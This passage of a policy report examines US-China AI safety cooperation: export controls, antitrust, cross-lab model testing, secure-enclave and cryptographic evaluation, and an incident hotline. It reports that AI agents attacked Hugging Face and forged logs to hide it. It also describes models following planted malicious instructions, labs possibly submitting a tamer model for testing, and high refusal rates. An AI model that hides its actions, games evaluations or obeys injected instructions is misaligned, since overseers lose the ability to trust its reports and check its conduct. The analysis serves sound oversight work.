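On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft leaves out technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. The draft also doesn't restrict foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or other online services. The ministry accepted comments until November 15 but required companies to start registering certain transfers immediately.

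The 23 AI entries are part of a larger revision that would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict another 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defense, central government functions or critical information systems. A Chinese lab would probably be unable to discuss the inner workings of such a model with an American partner, even to improve safety. Exporters could still apply for permission to transfer the restricted technologies.

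Open-weight releases have continued under the new system. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by October 22, according to a social media account linked to state television. Safety researchers abroad should therefore still be able to study many Chinese models. Learning about unpublished training methods will be harder, and American labs would be just as reluctant to share theirs.

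Chinese officials could use export controls to allow safety work or to obstruct it. The existing catalogue (translated by Georgetown's CSET, 2025) allows restrictions to protect human health or safety. The commerce ministry said the new draft was partly meant to prevent the misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that the draft appeared while the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety, so Beijing evidently considers export controls compatible with cooperation.

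Data are covered by separate laws. China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, restrict transfers of personal information and of "important data", which is information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Under rules issued in March 2024, data from academic cooperation are exempt if they contain no personal information or important data. A set of artificial test questions would probably qualify, but records of real users' conversations probably would not, even if researchers wanted them only to study a model's failures.

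### Could a safety agreement break antitrust law?

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Research collaboration is usually lawful, because courts weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research project can limit the damages they would owe if they lost a lawsuit. The act doesn't protect exchanges of prices, sales figures or other commercial information that the research doesn't need.

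In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical information about cyber threats if they designed the exchange properly. A warning about a dangerous flaw in AI training resembles a report of a cyber threat. Companies have had less general guidance since December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but they can still ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan.

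Agreements about when to release or train models are riskier. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist called for "voluntary slowdowns" until developers had shared safety standards, Thorbecke reports. A company may slow down on its own, but if several competitors agree to do so, customers may wait longer for better products, and a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output. The companies would argue that they were preventing serious harm, but American courts have often been reluctant to accept public safety as a justification for restricting competition.

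Chinese law raises the same problem. The Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or the development of new technology. It allows exemptions for agreements that improve technology or serve certain public interests, but the companies have to show that their agreement qualifies and doesn't severely restrict competition.

Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to cooperation on risk thresholds than the danger of leaking know-how. Labs could safely exchange their definitions of a dangerous cyber capability and the tests they use to detect it. Promising each other not to release any model that crossed the threshold would reveal no additional know-how, but the labs would need antitrust advice in both countries.

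## Can one side test the other's models without learning how they are built?

Two labs could agree on what counts as a dangerous capability and still disagree about whether a particular model has it. Settling that disagreement requires testing the model. Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations among the riskier subjects for cooperation, but an evaluation has several parts, and some reveal much more than others.

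### What each part of a test gives away

Consider a test of whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

| Part of the test | In this example | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Compare people who have the model's help with people who don't | Very little |
| Questions | Problems that experts have written and kept private | Which problems experts think hold amateurs back |
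| Elicitation | Prompts, tools and extra training that bring out the model's full ability | How to get more out of its own models |
| Results | A pass or fail, a score, or the model's full answers | How capable the model is; full answers can also serve as training data |
| Access to the model | A customer account, a version without safeguards, or the weights | Anything from a few answers to the whole model |

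The testing method is the easiest part to share. The US standards agency, NIST, has written a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from an AI system's help. Chinese and American labs can both read the draft, and NIST is taking public comments on it until February 22, 2027.

The questions need much more protection because they could guide someone who wanted to build a weapon. They also lose their value if a developer trains a model on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of roughly half of 31 models.

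NIST's AI testing center, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), keeps its biology questions private. It used them in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu. CAISI recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. This kind of test doesn't need a full answer key, which would be the most dangerous part to leak. However, it can't distinguish useful instructions from confident but wrong ones.

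Elicitation can be harmless. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its math tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. In a biological test, though, the best elicitation technique may be a trick that gets past the model's refusals, which criminals could also use.

Access is the hardest part of testing to grant to a rival. CAISI measured the full ability of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by testing versions the public can't use, with the outer safeguards switched off. An American lab that gave a Chinese tester the same access would be letting the tester use a model that is more likely to answer dangerous questions.

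### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Competing labs have already tested each other's models without sharing their weights or training methods. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) reached Anthropic's models through the public API, the connection that paying customers' software uses. Both labs relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

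The results were useful to both companies. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but invented more. Claude followed developers' instructions very well when users tried to override them, but it was worse than the two OpenAI models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI also said that Anthropic had tried scenarios that OpenAI's usual tests did not cover.

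OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each lab knew its own models better and had more access to them. It saw some of Claude's written reasoning, which is valuable for distillation, and published a few passages. But a paying customer could have obtained most of that material.

The two labs then tried to agree on a contract for testing each other's models. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had nearly done so. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the terms. Each lab would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data. These terms would have protected the labs' secrets fairly well, but they excluded unreleased models, whose dangers outsiders know least about.

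Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the two labs reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two obstacles. A tester could train its own model on the answers (distillation), and a written warning from a rival could expose a lab to lawsuits if it released the model anyway. Elon Musk, who has proposed similar cross-testing, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". Either concern could have ended the deal, but there is no evidence that one did. Relations had not broken down, since OpenAI said that same month that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

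An American and a Chinese lab would have the same concerns about lawsuits and distillation, and would also face export rules and two suspicious governments. Even so, the 2025 tests show that labs can learn a good deal about a rival's released models through ordinary customer access.

### American tests of Chinese models

The US government has tested several Chinese models without needing their developers' permission. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their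 work.

That December, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. Its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party talking points in the test when the questions were in Chinese, compared with 7 percent in English.

In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. To combine scores from different tests, CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together:

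*chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

On CAISI's published scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so the odds differ by a factor of:

*10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14*

On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 14 times out of 15.

CAISI's choice of tests explains much of the disagreement with DeepSeek. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. DeepSeek may have trained on public questions, but the comparison can't prove that because PortBench tests a different skill. The gap was just as large on a hacking benchmark that CAISI had made public. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it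 couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI in July 2026 to test the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

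GLM-5.2 did better than earlier Chinese models on some of the safety tests. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked it. It also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models did, though still far more than American models did.

### How fair are the American evaluations?

CAISI tested the safeguards of American and Chinese models under different conditions. It tested American models with their companies' outer filters switched on, as ordinary customers would use them. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its online service. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's service might give different results.

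CAISI's approach makes sense for a biological-risk test because an attacker can download the weights too. Attackers can also retrain the model to stop refusing, which CAISI didn't try, so the true risk may be higher than it measured. But the results provide little evidence of how well Z.ai protects people who use its own website.

The evaluations also have an openly political purpose. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which gives the center's new name and duties, includes the goal "to ensure U.S. dominance of international SI [super intelligence] standards". A Chinese developer would have good reason to doubt that a tester with that goal is neutral. Outsiders also can't repeat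 the private tests to check the scores.

Still, CAISI has published results that favor Chinese companies. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. An agency producing only propaganda would probably have left out the 2026 result. The measure of agreement with Communist Party talking points is more political and has little to do with whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

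### Who can test whom?

Anyone with enough computing power can test a Chinese open-weight model. Z.ai's download page for its newer model, *GLM-5.3*, includes instructions for running it locally. The tester can keep the questions private, repeat the test at will and retrain the model to see what an attacker might achieve. Downloading the model reveals its design but not how the developer trained it.

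Chinese testers can't examine the best American models in the same way. The weights are secret, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Chinese researchers can download American open-weight models, but these are well behind the closed ones. If an American lab says its best model refuses to help with biological weapons, a Chinese institute mostly has to trust the lab or rely on American and British tests.

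This imbalance gives the US government less reason to want a testing agreement, because it already gets much of what it wants without one. It still lacks access to unreleased Chinese models and to the developers' knowledge of what went wrong in training. China would gain more from an agreement to test released models, and American labs would bear most of the risk.

The imbalance could shrink. Quartz reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. The export rules Beijing proposed in October would not stop foreigners from downloading models that are already open.

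Chinese companies may also delay releases themselves. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted partners tested the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

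If Beijing did close its best models, American testers would have to send their questions to a Chinese company's servers. The company could read the questions, and the testers couldn't be sure which model had answered. Testers already faced some of these limits with Kimi K3. Britain and the United States published their results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, and had run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. A wider closure would deprive American testers of a lot of information. It would also give both countries the same problem, and so a better reason to find ways to test models that neither side is willing to hand over.

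### A tester that both sides trust

The simplest solution is to have an outside organization that both labs trust run the test. The labs agree on the test and on which results to release, and the tester gets access to both models and reports only those results. For a biological-risk test, it might report only whether each model stayed below an agreed danger level. Neither lab would see the answers from the other's model, so neither could use them for distillation.

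The tester itself would still learn a lot. If it used a customer account, it would see the model's answers and the lab would see the tester's questions. A contract can forbid both sides from keeping what they see, but neither can easily check that the other complies. If the tester received the weights, it would become another target for spies.

Finding a tester that Washington and Beijing would both accept is also hard. The American center has a duty to promote American dominance, and its British counterpart works closely with it. An institute in a country with good relations with both, such as Singapore, might be more acceptable. Singapore's AI safety institute has already tested a closed American model, using a technique that requires less trust.

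### Running the test on secure hardware

The technique uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model this way. The enclave kept the test questions hidden from Google and the model's weights hidden from the testers.

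The process has five main steps:

1. One side rents a machine with secure chips. The chips encrypt everything in the machine's memory with a temporary key that software can't read out.
2. The machine produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. A fingerprint here is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. Both sides compare it with the code they expect.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections.
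4. Each side reviews the program that the other wants to run. A lab can black out secret parts, and the system checks that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
5. When both sides have approved, the machine runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

Two groups tested Gemini. AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent AI audits, used questions that no model had ever processed, including some on biological, chemical and nuclear hazards. Singapore's institute used its own private questions about harmful content. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them by hand, so they saw what Gemini wrote, though Google didn't. In principle, an enclave can release a score without the answers.

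Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5 percent, a figure from tests that the chipmaker NVIDIA described in 2023. People's time is the larger burden. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe an earlier trial with Anthropic and the British institute. Agreeing on and running a test of five biology questions took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and the computers accounted for only 71 seconds of that. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, so Anthropic wasn't risking any secrets.

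Size is a bigger problem. The Gemini test ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's weights, at about 2.8 terabytes, would need:

*2,800 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 35 chips*

That leaves room only for the weights. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to many connected machines but haven't yet done so. The timing of messages between chips could also reveal something about a model's design, according to the earlier trial.

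The Gemini test still required considerable trust in Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chipmaker don't conspire against them. Google owned both the model and the cloud. Its services also checked the machine's fingerprint, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge increased the trust placed in Google. They also couldn't replace all of Google's private code with approved open-source operations, so the testers accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect.

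AVERI was willing to accept that, but a Chinese government laboratory probably wouldn't be. The secure processors in these trials came from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, all American companies, so a Chinese tester would have to trust that none of them had helped the US government read its biology questions. If the test ran on Chinese chips instead, the American lab would have the same worry about its weights. Researchers have also broken into earlier secure processors, for example by deliberately causing faults in them. Experts from two hostile governments could each inspect the machine and its software, but the inspection would take far longer than 28 minutes.

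The US government is interested in the technology. CAISI's *Announcement* describes a research agreement with OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran both trials. A domestic testing program could use the technology much sooner than a joint program with China.

### Proving mathematically that a model gave an answer

A cryptographic proof doesn't require trusting a chipmaker. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, called a commitment, which the developer can't later match to different weights. When the model answers a test question, the developer's computer also produces a proof that the committed weights gave that answer. The tester can check the proof without having the weights. Cryptographers call the proof "zero-knowledge" if it also keeps the weights secret.

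The proofs used to be practical only for small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer, with proofs of a few kilobytes each, but its published timings cover only small layers.

Two newer systems handle much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) used one graphics card to prove answers from models with about 30 billion parameters. The paper also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

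| System | Model size | Time to produce proofs | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 megabytes | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 141 megabytes | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 221 seconds for 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | About 19 megabytes per request | Yes |

At public prices for renting chips, Sable costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. A biological-risk test with 1,000 questions of that length would therefore cost:

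*1,000 × $0.064 = $64*

*1,000 × 92.5 seconds ≈ 26 hours on one graphics card*

A government could easily afford that. But Kimi K3 is seven times as large as the biggest model in the table, and nobody knows how much proofs for it would cost.

Sable is unsuitable for closed models because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that the weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, or 20 tests of 1,000 questions each. Sable also works only on a version of the model that does all its calculations in whole numbers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this version and the original agreed on the most likely next token only 86.3 percent of the time. Unless the lab also gave customers the whole-number version, the proof would be about a slightly different model from the one they use.

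FlashProve hides the weights, but each proof normally checks only one token. It can check a whole reply under a looser standard, which a shortened reply still passes. In a biological-risk test, a developer could therefore cut off an answer just before the dangerous part and still supply a valid proof. Solberg designed Sable to check the whole reply, including where it stops.

With all these systems, the tester also knows the basic design of the calculation being proved. Llama and Qwen are open-weight models, so their designs were already public. Even with its weights hidden, a closed lab might have to reveal how many layers its model has and how they fit together, which a competitor would like to know.

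Checking only a sample of the calculation takes less computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that produces a proof in milliseconds by revealing the values along one path through the model. It can miss cheating outside that path, and each proof exposes a few of the model's weights. This might suit a Chinese open-weight model running on somebody else's servers, but an American lab with closed weights would have to limit how often anyone used it.

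### Is the tested model the one people use?

All three approaches can fail if a developer submits one model for testing and gives customers another. A lab could submit a cautious version that refuses every biology question and sell a more helpful one. The enclave would work and the proof would be valid, but the test results would be for the wrong model. Selective testing already happens on public rankings. Trask and colleagues cite a frontier lab that privately tested 27 versions of a model on a popular ranking site and published the best result.

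A tester with only customer access would have trouble noticing the switch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that substitutes another model at random, or recognizes test questions and sends only those to the advertised model. Suppose the provider uses a substitute for 1 percent of requests. The chance that at least one of 300 test questions reaches it is:

*1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent*

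But the tester still has to recognize which answer came from the substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) does this by calculating how likely the advertised model was to write each answer, which requires a copy of that model's weights. An American tester could use the method on a company that claims to be running a Chinese open-weight model, but a Chinese tester couldn't use it on Claude because Claude's weights aren't public.

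The developer could instead commit to a fingerprint before the test and let outsiders check it against the public service afterwards. Microsoft already runs an AI service on secure hardware that lets users verify that it is running the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). If a lab ran its whole service this way, switching models unnoticed would be much harder. The lab would need a new test, or at least a new fingerprint, after each update.

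These checks can't cover a model the lab uses only internally. A tester could verify every answer customers receive and still know nothing about a more dangerous system that the lab hasn't disclosed.

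## What can an incident report leave out and still be useful?

Outsiders may first hear of a lab's undisclosed model when it causes an accident. If the lab stays silent, other developers can repeat the mistake, and if the model has entered a foreign government's computers, that government may mistake the accident for an attack. But a full account could show a rival how capable the model is and where the lab's defenses are weak. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but they did not say what a report should contain.

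### The channel agreed in Washington

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the idea with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York the weekend before the two presidents met. Bessent called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the channel later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but it doesn't appear in the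 Chinese wording. The difference probably won't matter unless one side later argues that the channel covers only the most advanced models.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech on November 10. Besides the alerts, the two governments expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Each government would report serious incidents involving its own models, rather than every incident it knows about.

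A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents each would have to report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On November 19 the presidents met again in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

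Whether the channel works could depend on who staffs it. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade officials have good access to their leaders, but they may not know what to ask about a misbehaving model, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks. The two governments plan a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They have not explained which channel they would use for an accident with a military AI system.

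### Why a hotline needs agreed thresholds

A hotline gives officials a way to reach each other but no rule for when to use it. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network during a test gone wrong. American officials would have to decide within hours whether to admit it, and the developer's lawyers would probably advise against it. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion coming from American computers. Christopher LaRoche argues in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

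If two governments agree on which incidents they must report, the absence of a report is also informative. For example, if both had promised to report any loss of control over a model within 12 hours, Chinese officials who found an American model intruding on their systems and heard nothing in that time could conclude that the Americans hadn't noticed the intrusion, were hiding it or had ordered it. Without such a promise, they would learn very little from not receiving a report.

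The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes a 1971 U.S.-Soviet agreement that made nuclear weapons accidents an explicit reason to use the line and also covered warnings of planned missile launches. An officer who had to report an accident could then cite the agreement instead of arguing for a concession to the enemy.

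The reporting threshold is hard to set. If governments had to report every unauthorized action by an AI agent, the recipients would soon stop treating reports as urgent. If the threshold were very high, governments would report nothing until the damage was done. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets one of its thresholds at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The European Union's rules for computer failures at financial companies use several lower limits, including 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and effects in at least two member states.

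### Eight criteria for raising the alarm

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to set thresholds for AI incidents. It draws on ideas from public health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety, and arranges eight criteria in a sequence.

| Step | What officials ask |
|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help cause the incident, and how certain is that? |
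| 2 | Do existing rules exclude it, as some do for military systems? |
| 3 | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? |
| 5 | What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is it? |
| 6 | Will containing it take more than one country? |
| 7 | Has it done permanent damage that also affects other countries? |
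| 8 | Was it a near miss that revealed a fault others may share? |

Officials "escalate" an incident if it needs international coordination, "alert" other countries if they should know about it, and otherwise "discard" it.

A yes at step 3 means escalating immediately, even if nobody has been hurt. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues justify early reports when there is little time to act, the harm would probably be severe and irreversible, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. For example, a developer might see its model help someone with a weapon but have no way of knowing whether that person built it.

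Current laws mostly require incident reports only after harm occurs. On one reading of SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. An international channel with the same rule would miss the period when a warning could help most.

Step 4 lets officials combine incidents that look minor individually. In one case, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rank at level 2 or 3 on the five-level severity scale, but Gomez and colleagues rated the images together at level 4 or 5.

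The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents and escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. They discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. This is a modest test, since the researchers wrote the criteria, chose the cases and graded them, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Two of the escalated cases, including Grok, did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical definitions, so the decision to escalate them depended on judgment about the combined harm.

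American and Chinese officials would probably disagree about such cases. They would more easily agree on a short list like step 3, because whether someone has stolen a model's weights is mainly a question of fact.

### Calls that nobody answered

Even a clear threshold is useless if nobody answers the hotline. The United States and China opened a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and added a military line, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. The public record on both lines comes from Ruhl and from Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

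| Year | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the hotline between the capitals went unanswered |
| 2001 | Collision of two military aircraft near Hainan | Calls on the same hotline went unanswered |
| 2020 | Chinese fear of a surprise American attack | The top American general reportedly used the military line to reassure his counterpart |
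| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China left the military line dormant and canceled other military talks |
| 2023 | Chinese balloon over the United States | China left the military line dormant |

Ruhl cautions that most crisis communications are classified, so the public record may leave out calls that worked. The known failures are still discouraging. China has sometimes cut contact to show displeasure, and an accident caused by an American model would give it a reason to be displeased.

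The military line is also too slow. Setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice, and an attack on computer networks could be over by then. A written notice would require less of the recipient than a call between generals, because China's engineers could read it and protect their systems even if their leaders refused to talk to Washington.

### What the IAPS researchers propose

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published a provisional design for a channel after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, several months before the governments agreed on one. Their proposed channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts about incidents. Officials would not use it to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy.

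Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a single event in which an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The system may have malfunctioned, or someone may have misused or tampered with it. Their examples include criminals stealing the weights of a frontier model and a hijacked AI system attacking power or water networks in several countries. They would handle hostile acts by a government through other channels.

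On this last point, Elmgren and Koh differ from Gomez and colleagues, who deliberately ignore intent. Ignoring intent makes sense for disease, because health officials have to contain an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. But one of the ten test cases was an espionage campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude. The Gomez criteria call for escalating it, and on a channel with only two members, Washington would have to tell Beijing about an operation it suspected Beijing of running. Elmgren and Koh's exclusion is more sensible here, although officials often can't tell in the first hours whether a state is behind an attack.

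Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end with technical help from CAISI, the government's AI testing center. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Both pairs combine diplomats with people who understand models. The trade officials who have led the talks so far may lack that expertise. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts.

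A second IAPS proposal deals with the work around the channel. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers from the two countries discuss safety at sea. The meetings would have four functions:

1. Agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents.
2. Exchange routine information about risks, incidents and domestic rules.
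3. Set up procedures for notifying each other.
4. Review incidents afterwards.

A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The smaller groups could agree before an accident on what deserves a warning, and discuss afterwards whether the warning was useful. The maritime talks are an encouraging precedent because they began in 1998 and still exist, although they were among the meetings China canceled in 2022.

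The weakness of a voluntary channel is that a government can stay silent without breaking a promise. But neither country seems likely to accept a binding duty to report its own accidents, and a voluntary arrangement with clear definitions would at least establish what each side expects of the other.

Governments also have to learn about accidents before they can report them. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory domestic reporting because developers see most dangers first and have the least incentive to report them. Elmgren and Koh concede that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but think waiting for it to mature would take too long.

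### Urgent warnings and slower lessons

Some incident reports are urgent warnings that the recipient has to act on within hours. The sender should describe what is happening, whether it is continuing, which systems could be next, and how to recognize and stop it. The warning can leave out the cause, which is often still unknown at that point.

The other kind of report explains a past failure so that developers can avoid repeating it. Its readers need the cause and the fix, but not the date, the victim's name or the model's name. A warning and a lesson can therefore each omit much of what makes the other sensitive. Nuclear plant operators have shared such lessons with one another in confidence for decades.

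In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face and forged logs to hide what they had done. Chinese developers distribute models through Hugging Face, so they would have wanted to know at once whether anyone had tampered with their files. They could have checked the files without learning how the agents organized themselves or why they attacked. Developers who run large groups of agents would want that explanation later, once investigators had worked it out.

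The agents had forged logs, so investigators could easily have got the first account wrong. Anyone sending a warning should therefore state how confident they are in it and correct the warning as the facts become clearer.

Waiting to share a lesson also makes it less sensitive, because engineers may have repaired the fault and replaced the model by then. The best Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so a Chinese lab would probably learn little it could use from a description of what an American model could do a year earlier.

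Some harms build up so gradually that no particular moment calls for a warning. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If officials treated this as an ongoing emergency, the alarm would never stop. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a baseline and raising the alarm when the rate climbs unusually far above it. Companies currently use different definitions, so they would first have to agree on what to count. Regular meetings are a better place to do that than a hotline.

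Sharing lessons regularly may also keep the urgent channel working. Elmgren and Koh recommend routine exchanges outside emergencies, so that the people at each end know each other and their equipment works when they need it.

### Anthropic's test accidents, field by field

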